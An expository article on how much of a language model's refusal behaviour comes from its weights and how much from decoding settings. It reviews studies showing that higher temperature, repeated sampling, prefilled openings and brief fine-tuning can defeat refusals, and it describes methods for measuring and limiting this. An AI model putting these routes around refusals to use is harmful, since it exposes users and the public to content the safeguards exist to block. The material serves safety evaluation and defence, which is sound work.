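# How much of a language model's aligned behaviour comes from its weights and how much from decoding

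## What do the weights fix, and what does the decoding procedure decide?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next piece. A decoding procedure, which is ordinary code with a few settings, then picks one. Alignment is the training that gets a model to behave as its developers intend, for example by declining harmful requests, telling the truth and reporting accurately how sure it is. The behaviour a user sees always comes from the weights and the decoding procedure together.

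Good behaviour that comes from the weights should persist when someone changes the decoding settings. If it depends on those settings, a safety test run at one setting is weak evidence about a product that ships with another.

### From prompt to answer

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, work through one step with a toy customer-service model. The context is "refund order please" and there are four candidate tokens. The network condenses the context into a list of numbers *h*. Each candidate *i* has its own learned list *w*ᵢ and an offset *b*ᵢ, and its score is

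zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

These raw scores are the logits. In the toy they come out at 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At temperature T = 1, the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Halving the temperature raises the probability of the most likely token to 0.869 and lowers that of the denial to 0.001, while doubling it gives 0.453 and 0.079. Temperature changes neither the logits nor the ranking of the tokens. The ratio of any two tokens' probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T), so it depends only on the gap between their logits divided by the temperature.

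The decoding procedure then picks a token and appends it to the context, and the network scores the whole vocabulary again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The distribution over complete answers is too large to list in full. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different strings of twenty tokens. In practice, one learns about the distribution by sampling answers. Because every token becomes context for those after it, one different choice early on can change the rest of the answer.

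### Ways of picking the token

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. The softmax formula is undefined at temperature T = 0 because it divides by T, but as T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. Software that offers a "temperature 0" setting therefore usually switches to greedy decoding.

Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose starting state depends on a number called the seed. The probabilities can be pictured as segments laid end to end between 0 and 1. The generator produces a number in that range, and sampling picks the token whose segment contains it. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, the answer is the same every time.

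Drawing from the full distribution with no adjustment, or pure sampling, has a bad history. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried it on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that year, and got incoherent text. They blamed what they called the unreliable tail: tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up fairly often. Searching for the most probable text was no better, since it led to bland passages and endless loops. Their remedy was nucleus sampling, also known as top-p. It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales them to sum to one, and samples from those. (An older rule, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens however the probabilities are spread.)

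Min-p sampling, described in *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least some fraction, typically 0.05 or 0.1, of the top token's. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence about rainbows breaks off after "dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. At temperature 3, top-p sampling raises this to only 38.2%, while min-p raises it to 80.9% because "sunlight" is the only other token it keeps.

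This looks like a drawer of unrelated tricks, but Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, fit them into one optimisation problem. At each step the decoder chooses a distribution q over tokens that maximises

Σᵥ q(v) s(v) − λ Ω(q)

Here s(v) is the model's score for token v, Ω is a penalty on the shape of q, and λ is the penalty's strength. If Ω is the negative entropy, it penalises putting all the probability on one token. Setting the derivative to zero then gives q(v) proportional to exp(s(v) / λ), which is softmax with temperature λ. With λ at zero the solution is greedy decoding, and limiting q to a shortlist of tokens gives top-k and top-p.

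In the formula, the weights supply s and the decoder supplies everything else. This division is less clear when the decoder uses a second model to reweight tokens or choose among finished answers, because that model has its own trained weights.

### What training does to the weights

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, so it tends to continue documents rather than answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, points out that a base model given a quiz question may well produce another one, because quiz questions tend to come in lists in its training text.

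An aligned model is a base model that has been trained further, in stages that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups under "post-training". First, developers collect instructions paired with good responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. Then, in preference training, people compare several of the model's own answers. In the standard version, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers fit a reward model to those comparisons and train the language model to score well on it, usually subtracting a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from the reference copy's. Reinforcement learning can also use rewards from a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its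 tests.

All of these stages work by changing logits, not by adding a separate refusal rule. A model trained to refuse a request gives high probability to tokens that begin and continue a refusal, but other tokens keep some probability because softmax never gives any token exactly zero.

### The behaviours in question

A refusal is an answer that declines a request, but many answers decline only in part. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sorts responses into three classes: those that refuse or redirect the user towards safety, those that give limited information with caveats, and those that comply outright. A study's refusal rate depends partly on whether it counts the middle class as refusals.

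A model is truthful when what it says is true, and honest when it says what it internally represents as true. A model that repeats a common misconception it learned in training is honest but not truthful, and a model that represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one to please the user is neither. Truthfulness can be checked against the world, but testing honesty is much harder because it requires evidence about what the model represents.

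A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The model can state its confidence in the answer ("I'm fairly sure"), or a researcher can compute it from the token probabilities. Changing the temperature changes those probabilities and therefore the computed confidence, so a calibration error doesn't have to come from the weights.

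### Two ways to separate the causes

Larsen tested the effect of decoding by keeping the weights fixed and varying the temperature and seed. The experiment ran each of 876 harmful prompts twenty times on each of four models, using four temperatures and five seeds. Because the model and prompt are the same across each set of twenty runs, any difference between those runs comes from the decoding, apart from small numerical effects in the hardware and mistakes by the AI judge that labels the answers.

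The other test keeps the decoding fixed and changes the weights, normally by comparing a base model with its aligned version. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, sampled both kinds of model from the Llama families at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens per step. Alignment training cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as ten at the start of an answer, from about 12 to 1.2. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the weights, because Yang and colleagues put the aligned models' prompts in the official chat format, as normal use requires, so the input changed too.

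Neither test yields a percentage, such as "80% weights", because the two causes interact. The weights determine how much decoding can change the output. Suppose two competing tokens have logits 10 apart. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 then lowers the likelier token's probability from 0.99995 to 0.993, which hardly anyone would notice. If the gap is 2, the same change lowers it from 0.88 to 0.73. Yang and colleagues similarly explain that decoding methods have a weak effect on aligned models because there are few plausible alternatives left to cut.

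### Why temperature 1 is the reference point

Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation is the natural baseline for judging what decoding changes. Pre-training fits the weights by making real text as probable as possible under the softmax at T = 1, so the weights encode the probabilities at that temperature. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) expresses temperature as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, which changes nothing at T = 1. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats pure sampling as the case in which the decoder's reshaping step leaves the distribution unchanged. This baseline is for separating the effects of decoding from those of the weights, and it doesn't necessarily produce good text, as the GPT-2 gibberish shows.

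Greedy decoding is therefore an intervention, and about the strongest one the temperature setting allows, although people often treat it as a neutral way to get the model's "real" answer without the noise. A small calculation shows what it removes.

In a simplified example, a model given a harmful prompt has only two possible first tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer. The example ignores that real answers can change course later. If the refusing token has probability 0.97, the logit gap is ln(0.97 / 0.03) = 3.48. Sampling at temperature 0.5 or 2 divides the gap by that number, which gives refusal probabilities of 0.999 and 0.85. The table adds two cases in which the tokens' probabilities are closer, and two truncation rules.

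| Decoding | Weights give refusal 0.97 | Weights give refusal 0.51 | Weights give refusal 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling, T = 1 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| T = 2 | 0.85 | 0.505 | 0.475 |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p at 0.9 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| T = 1, min-p at 0.1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

In the 0.97 column, about 300 of 10,000 samples at temperature 1 would begin with the compliant token, but an evaluator who decodes greedily would see none of them. Top-p and min-p also exclude that token at these common settings, because its probability of 0.03 is too low for either to keep it. So a study that samples at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9, as Yang and colleagues do, stays close to the model's own distribution but removes the low-probability tokens that can lead to rare failures like this one.

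The other two columns show near-ties. Weights that give refusal a probability of 0.51 are almost the same as weights that give it 0.45, yet under greedy decoding the first model always refuses and the second never does. A model at 0.97 also always refuses, so greedy decoding makes it look identical to the model at 0.51. Greedy decoding is also least repeatable at near-ties. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traced most of the variation that users see at temperature 0 to server load. The number of requests a server processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last bit can then swap the top two tokens when their scores are nearly equal.

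With more than two candidate tokens, greedy decoding can pick one that leads to the less likely decision. Suppose "Sorry" has probability 0.30, the first token of "I can't" has 0.25, and "Sure" has 0.45. The refusing openings add up to 0.55, but greedy decoding picks "Sure" because it is the most likely single token.

It also does not find the most likely complete answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities, is different from sharpening the probabilities of complete answers. Suppose token A has probability 0.4 and leads to a single answer, while token B has probability 0.6 and leads to three answers, each with probability 0.2. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the token probabilities and picks A 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers instead would pick A 57% of the time. A low temperature therefore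 favours the more likely next token, even when each answer it leads to is less likely.

Evidence from real models agrees with the arithmetic. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) found that greedy evaluation understated how often models produced harmful text. Those models were small and are now old. *Leak@k* (2025) makes a similar objection to greedy decoding in tests of unlearning, the attempt to train particular knowledge out of a model.

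*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the greedy answer, rather than sampling at temperature 1, as its baseline. It treats that answer as the model's decision and counts a sampled answer as a failure when it departs from a greedy refusal. This is reasonable for keeping refusals steady as the temperature rises, because an engineer needs one fixed decision per prompt to preserve. But it is a poor baseline for measuring how much the weights and decoding each contribute. A prompt that the model refuses 45% of the time at temperature 1 is classed as one it doesn't refuse, and the refusals that sampling produces for that prompt are not counted.

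## Do refusals change when only the temperature or random seed changes?

Refusals change on a minority of prompts. Larsen tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety research. Each model answered each prompt twenty times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and with top-p and top-k switched off. The flip rate, which is the share of prompts that drew more than one class of response (refusal, partial answer or compliance) over the twenty runs, was between 18% and 28%, depending on the model.

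| Model | Flip rate, five seeds at T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | Flip rate, all twenty runs | Answers that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.3% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.8% | 92.5% |

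Temperature matters most for Llama 3.1 8B, whose flip rate more than quadruples between T = 0 and T = 1. Raising the temperature above 0.3 hardly changes the flip rate of Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also refuses far more often than the other models but has the highest overall flip rate, so a model that refuses often may still do so inconsistently.

Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so the flips at T = 0 must come from the rounding differences that batching causes. Larsen found that 73.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's greedy answers were identical across seeds, compared with only 17.6% of Qwen 2.5 7B's. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests written in code, reports that 12% to 58% of greedy answers repeated exactly from one run to the next, and that the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. This flip rate is lower than Larsen's partly because Larsen's five runs and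 three possible labels offer more chances to disagree. Since some verdicts flip even without sampling, only the increase above the T = 0 column can be attributed to temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B at T = 1, that increase is 18.5 percentage points of the 23.6% flip rate.

### How much of the flipping is real?

A flip is a change in the label that another language model, the judge, assigns to a model's answers. Larsen used two judges. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 32% of prompts flipped for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. The two judges agreed on 89% of 35,040 answers from two of the models, and their most common disagreement was over answers that Llama 70B called refusals and Haiku called partial. When Larsen counted only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

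Larsen concludes that about two-thirds of the flipping is real, and treats this as a minimum because some of the discarded answers were probably ambiguous rather than misjudged. That seems fair. When two runs of Llama 3.1 8B produced exactly the same text, the label changed only 0.2% of the time, so the judge is at least consistent. But it can't sharply distinguish a hedged answer from a refusal, and a small change in wording may move an answer from one label to the other.

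How partial answers are counted affects the flip rate more than the choice of judge does. Counting them as refusals lowers the average flip rate across the four models from 24.9% to 11.4%, while counting them as compliance lowers it to 17.8%. So on more than half of the prompts that flip, the model only moves between refusing and partially answering. For someone worried about harmful output, the 11.4% figure, still about one prompt in nine, is more relevant.

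Many of the unstable prompts are also not typical examples of harmful requests. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers fall in the same class. Of the 112 prompts that asked for copyrighted text, 89.3% were unstable, and the models complied with 45.9% of them. The unstable share was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and zero for self-harm, though there were only 15 self-harm prompts. The categories are approximate because they came from keyword matching. But the pattern fits the arithmetic of temperature, where sampling decides between options that are nearly tied. Training presumably taught the models clearly how to respond to self-harm prompts but gave them mixed signals about reciting a page of a novel, which would leave refusing and complying nearly tied when they are asked for one.

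Other work suggests that changing the judge model or its instructions can shift a safety score more than changing the temperature does. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the same judge model but worded its instructions in twelve ways, and the share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of judge model was the largest source of variation in ratings on the AILuminate safety benchmark. A difference of a few points between two temperatures therefore means little unless the same judge, with the same instructions, scored both.

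### More flipping without more compliance

A model's flip rate can rise without the model complying more often. Llama 3.1 8B complied least at T = 1, in 3.0% of its answers, compared with 5.9% across all temperatures. Larsen suspects that higher temperatures produced less coherent text that didn't engage with the request. Another possible reason is that raising the temperature evens out the odds of refusing and answering. A prompt that the model would almost always refuse becomes slightly more likely to get an answer, but one that it would answer under greedy decoding becomes more likely to get a refusal. Because the model was about equally likely to refuse or answer a large group of copyright requests, the second effect could easily outweigh the first. Larsen's data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

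Other studies also find that the average changes little and does not always rise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared T = 0 with T = 0.7 on models that had been fine-tuned after alignment. Harmfulness was higher at T = 0.7 in all the Llama-based models, but results varied so much across five near-identical training runs that a single run might have led to a different conclusion. Temperature had no discernible effect in the Mistral-based models.

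In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Failure rates stayed about the same for GPT-4o, Gemma 3N E4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell from about 8% to about 3% for GPT-OSS 20B as temperature rose. Most of that model's failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, which Broadwater counts as failure, so the drop may have more to do with greedy decoding getting stuck in endless loops than with refusals.

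Up to T = 1, temperature affects which prompts the model refuses far more than how many it refuses. An operator who looks only at the overall refusal rate could miss changes in which prompts the model refuses.

### Which greedy refusals survive at T = 2?

Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures. They sampled from seven models, including recent Qwen and Gemma releases of up to 27 billion parameters, at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, with ten seeds each. Their 2,650 prompts came from three public collections. About half were requests a model should refuse, and the rest were harmless, though some had alarming wording. Three judge models labelled the answers by majority vote. On 50 answers that three of the researchers labelled by hand, the models' majority label matched the humans' 45 times.

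Ordinary language models tend to produce broken text at T = 2. In a pilot run, 99.97% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were broken at its default top-p of 0.9, so Howard and colleagues gave it a stricter truncation rule and left the other models on their recommended settings. With these settings, sampled answers kept the refusal the model gave under greedy decoding 91.9% of the time on average. The lowest rate was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one of the prompt collections. Both figures count broken answers as failures to keep the refusal.

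A per-sample average doesn't show what happens to individual prompts. For the prompts each model refuses under greedy decoding, the table gives the share that got a coherent non-refusal in at least one of ten samples. The last column gives this share under refusal-gated decoding, the team's remedy.

| Model | Sampling at T = 1 | Sampling at T = 2 | Refusal-gated decoding at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
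| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |

The first two columns help separate the effects of the weights from those of decoding. At T = 1, the setting closest to the weights' own distribution, Qwen2.5-7B already fails on 17.2% of the prompts it refuses under greedy decoding, so most of its failures at T = 2 were present in the weights and hidden by greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-8B fails on only 3.2% at T = 1, and most of its failures at T = 2 come from the higher temperature.

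Howard and colleagues' 3.2% and Larsen's 23.6% flip rate are both for Llama 3.1 8B at the same temperature, but they measure different things, and neither is a general measure of the model's instability. Larsen counts any change among three classes, on a prompt set heavy with copyright requests, and samples without truncation. Howard and colleagues start from prompts the model firmly refuses under greedy decoding, classify responses only as refusal or non-refusal, and cut off the unlikely tokens.

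Refusal-gated decoding restores the lost refusals without touching the weights. It works like this:

1. Before deployment, the operator compiles a list of openings that the particular model uses when it refuses, such as "I cannot". Part of the list is general and part comes from the model's own refusals on a set of practice prompts.
2. When a prompt arrives, the model begins a greedy answer. After each of the first three tokens, the program checks whether the text so far could still grow into a listed opening or already starts with one. "I" passes, because "I cannot" may follow.
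3. If the text fails the check, the program throws it away and samples an answer from the bare prompt at the high temperature.
4. If the text passes all three checks, greedy decoding carries on, and the program returns the greedy refusal as the answer. Should the text stop matching the list later on, the program discards it and samples as in step 3.

Because the program never continues from the discarded text, its answers to the prompts it releases have exactly the same distribution as under ordinary sampling. The method kept 98.3% of greedy refusals at T = 2 and added between 2.2% and 4.3% to the typical waiting time for a prompt the model doesn't refuse. Writing out a full greedy answer before deciding works equally well but takes nearly twice as long.

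The remaining failures come mostly from refusals that don't sound like refusals at the start. The gate missed about a fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, many of which open by deflecting or pushing back. When the gate misses one, the sampled answer is usually a refusal too, so Qwen2.5-7B lost only 4.3% of its greedy refusals.

Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the gate has a limit: it protects only one decision that the weights support, the greedy one, from the noise that high temperature adds. The gate does nothing if the greedy answer complies with a harmful prompt, and it makes the refusal permanent if the greedy answer wrongly refuses a harmless question.

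Sampling rarely turned harmless answers into harmful ones. Among prompts where the greedy answer was a harmless non-refusal, between 0.72% and 1.40% of samples at T = 2 were harmful. This is reassuring but perhaps not surprising. Harmless questions make up about half of all the prompts and probably most of this group, so the models had little opportunity to do harm.

### What repeated draws reveal

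Suppose a model fails to refuse a certain prompt with probability p each time, and the draws are independent. The chance that all n draws are refusals is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 3% chance of failing to refuse a prompt on each independent draw, the chance of at least one failure is 26% in ten draws and 95% in a hundred. A single test would usually show a refusal, so it can't establish that the prompt is safe over repeated use.

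A different model might always fail on 3% of prompts and never fail on the others. Its average failure rate would also be 3%, but drawing a hundred answers per prompt would find failures on the same 3% of prompts as drawing one.

| | Prompts with at least one failure: 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 3% of the time | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 3% of prompts always fail | 3% | 3% | 3% |

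A benchmark that takes one sample per prompt cannot tell these models apart. Even the error bars are the same. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the variance of a measured failure rate has two parts, one from differences between prompts and one from randomness within each prompt. With m prompts and K draws of each, it is

(1/m) × [ Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K ]

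where p varies from prompt to prompt. For the model that fails everywhere at 3%, Var(p) is zero and the other term is 0.0291 / K. For the model with fixed failures, Var(p) is 0.0291 and the other term vanishes. When K = 1 the two totals agree. With 1,000 prompts, both give a standard error of 0.54 percentage points. Raising K to 100 shrinks it to 0.05 in one case and leaves it at 0.54 in the other.

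For estimating the average failure rate, new prompts help at least as much as repeated draws on the same prompts, and usually more. Prompt sets tend to be small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, put the usual size at 100 to 500 and calculate that 75 failures on 150 prompts give a 95% interval of 42% to 58%. Repeated draws are still necessary to learn which prompts can fail at all, and how often.

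Real models lie between the two extremes. In Howard and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-7B at T = 1 failed to keep a greedy refusal in about 5.5% of samples, averaged over the three prompt collections. If every prompt carried that same risk, ten draws would expose failures on 43% of prompts. If all the failures came from prompts that always fail, the figure would be 5.5%. The actual figure was 17.2%, which is nearer to the second case. A minority of prompts accounted for the failures, and the other greedy refusals held in all ten draws.

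Larsen's data support the same conclusion. In 454 of the 3,504 model-prompt pairs, the model complied outright in at least one of twenty runs. In the median pair among those 454, it complied about half the time. These are near-ties between refusing and complying rather than rare slips, but twenty runs can easily miss rare slips. If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a prompt, there is an 82% chance that twenty runs will include no compliance.

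By the same arithmetic, a flip rate depends on the number of runs and is close to meaningless without that number. A prompt with a 3% chance of compliance would flip in 14% of tests with five runs and in 46% of tests with twenty. Larsen's figures for single temperatures are based on five runs and the overall figures on twenty, so part of the difference between them comes from the number of runs.

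### What one sample per prompt misses

Larsen measured how often a single run gives the same label as the majority of a prompt's runs. This agreement is 92.4% when the runs span all four temperatures. With the temperature fixed, it ranges from 97.7% at T = 0 to 94.2% at T = 1. Larsen therefore recommends at least three samples per prompt.

Labelling a prompt by the majority of its runs is sound advice for someone who wants a stable label, but it is an odd standard for safety. If a prompt draws compliance in three runs out of twenty, it counts as a refusal, and a single run that complies counts as an error. For a product that answers the same request from thousands of people, the three compliant runs are the result that matters. *Leak@k* raises a related objection about unlearning, that averaging the leakage per answer hides how it builds up as a user keeps asking.

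Scholten and colleagues offer a better way to interpret a small number of refusals. From the number of failures in n independent draws, they compute an upper limit on p, the probability of failure, at a chosen confidence level. With no failures, the 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3% after a hundred refusals, 26% after ten and 95% after one. A single refusal is therefore very little evidence of how the model handles a given prompt. One-sample benchmarks average over many prompts, so their overall rate can be accurate even when the evidence for nearly every individual prompt is weak.

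Broadwater tried to show what shallow testing misses. Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B scored almost the same, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, on 90 prompts with three greedy answers each. With a hundred greedy answers per prompt, Broadwater found failure rates of 19.5% and 7.8%. This comparison doesn't quite show that the extra answers revealed the difference between the models.

However, sampling more answers makes an average more precise and does not systematically raise or lower it. If Gemma's deep results are right, its expected score in the shallow test was about 0.88, and a score of 0.978 over 270 answers would be very unlikely. Something else must have differed between the two phases, possibly the scoring. The ratio between the models also depends on the definition of failure. The failure rates are 5.4% and 1.3% if only plainly harmful answers count, and 19.5% and 1.7% if answers that avoid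 the request without clearly refusing count too. The study does support the more modest claim that, for all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower under repeated sampling.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five aligned models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests, running each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at T = 1. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests, but it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but beyond 1,000 samples it gave them to more.

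With that many samples, judge errors become a serious concern. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would by itself produce a "failure" on 63% of prompts. But only 17.9% of Olmo's prompts ever failed, so the judge wrongly flagged at most about two in 100,000 of Olmo's answers, if its mistakes are spread evenly. It may err more often on another model's phrasing, but judge errors alone are unlikely to explain the large gap between Olmo and Llama. The safer reading is that many refusals in these models have a small chance of failing, and that this chance differs a great deal between models whose greedy scores are nearly equal.

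### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Ten thousand samples per prompt is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues cut the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They draw answers from an altered copy q of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer x:

estimate of p = (1/k) Σ h(x) × p_model(x) / q(x)

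Here k is the number of answers, and h(x) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not. If the altered copy is 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts for 1/5,000. The weighted average is correct in expectation, and the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

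A developer also needs to get from tested prompts to the far larger number that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, generalise the formula for repeated draws. If prompt i has its own failure probability pᵢ, and each prompt gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

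"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that the chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even when no single prompt fails often. The riskiest prompts in a million are probably missing from a test set of a thousand, so the paper estimates their risk from the worst prompts in the test set. It converts each prompt's probability of failure, p, to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. The paper fits that line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extends it to estimate the risk from rarer ones.

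Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases involving misuse. That margin is wide, but still useful when the alternative is a test that shows no failures. Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one particular harmful answer or keyword, because it can be calculated from the token probabilities without sampling. The true chance of some harmful answer is higher. The forecasts also rely heavily on the assumption that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request, not meant to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

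## Is refusal concentrated in the first few words of an answer?

In chat models that answer without reasoning first, refusal is mostly concentrated in the first few words. Models that reason in writing before they answer fit this pattern only partly, and it is less clear that alignment training leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. The location matters for the split between weights and decoding because, if a refusal depends on the first two or three tokens, one unlucky sample there can change the whole answer from refusal to compliance.

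### Stock phrases

The idea that refusal is concentrated in the first few words of an answer comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that are now long out of date. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The decoding settings probably made these openings more uniform than the weights alone would have, because they sampled with top-p at 0.6, which always picks the most likely token if its probability is at least 0.6.

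They then took the base models, which had not been trained to refuse, and had them continue answers that began with refusal phrases. GPT-4 graded each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Start of the answer | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma 7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
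| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model can finish a refusal because its training data contains many of them. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what was asked, while "I apologize" alone can be followed by a wider range of text.

So alignment training could make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin. The probability of a harmful answer splits into two factors:

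p(harmful answer) = p(its opening) × p(the rest, given that opening)

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero whatever the second factor is. Qi and colleagues called this kind of alignment shallow. The table shows that a refusing opening is nearly enough to prevent harm, but not that real alignment training changes only the opening. To test that, Qi and colleagues had to compare aligned and base models directly.

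### Comparing the models token by token

Per-token KL divergence measures how differently two models would choose the next token at the same point in the same text. Both models read a request and the first k − 1 tokens of an answer. Each then gives a probability to every token v that could come next, and the divergence at position k is

KL(k) = Σᵥ p_aligned(v) × ln [ p_aligned(v) / p_base(v) ]

Researchers measure the divergence in nats and average it over many requests. It is zero when the models agree exactly. For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens and the aligned model gives one of them a probability of 0.97. The divergence is 1.8 nats if the base model gives that token a probability of 0.14, and 0.5 nats if it gives it 0.53.

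Qi and colleagues measured how far aligned models' next-token probabilities diverged from their base models' on harmful answers that another model had written. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence was about 1.8 nats at the start and 0.5 further along. Once an answer is complying, then, the aligned model's predictions are much closer to the base model's. Consistent with this, aligned models often continued harmful text once it was past the opening.

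A few steps of further fine-tuning undid most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals, and also changed the model's probabilities most at the first tokens. This is weaker support than it looks, because it isn't independent of the first result. Fine-tuning has the strongest effect on tokens to which the model gives a low probability, and an aligned model gives compliant openings a very low probability.

### What the early peak leaves open

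Qi and colleagues concluded that most of the KL divergence between an aligned model and its base model comes from the first few tokens. That may not hold for Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence per token is highest at the start but most of the total could still come later. Three tokens at 1.8 nats each total 5.4 nats. If the later value of 0.5 nats per token held for another 97 tokens, those would add 48.5 nats.

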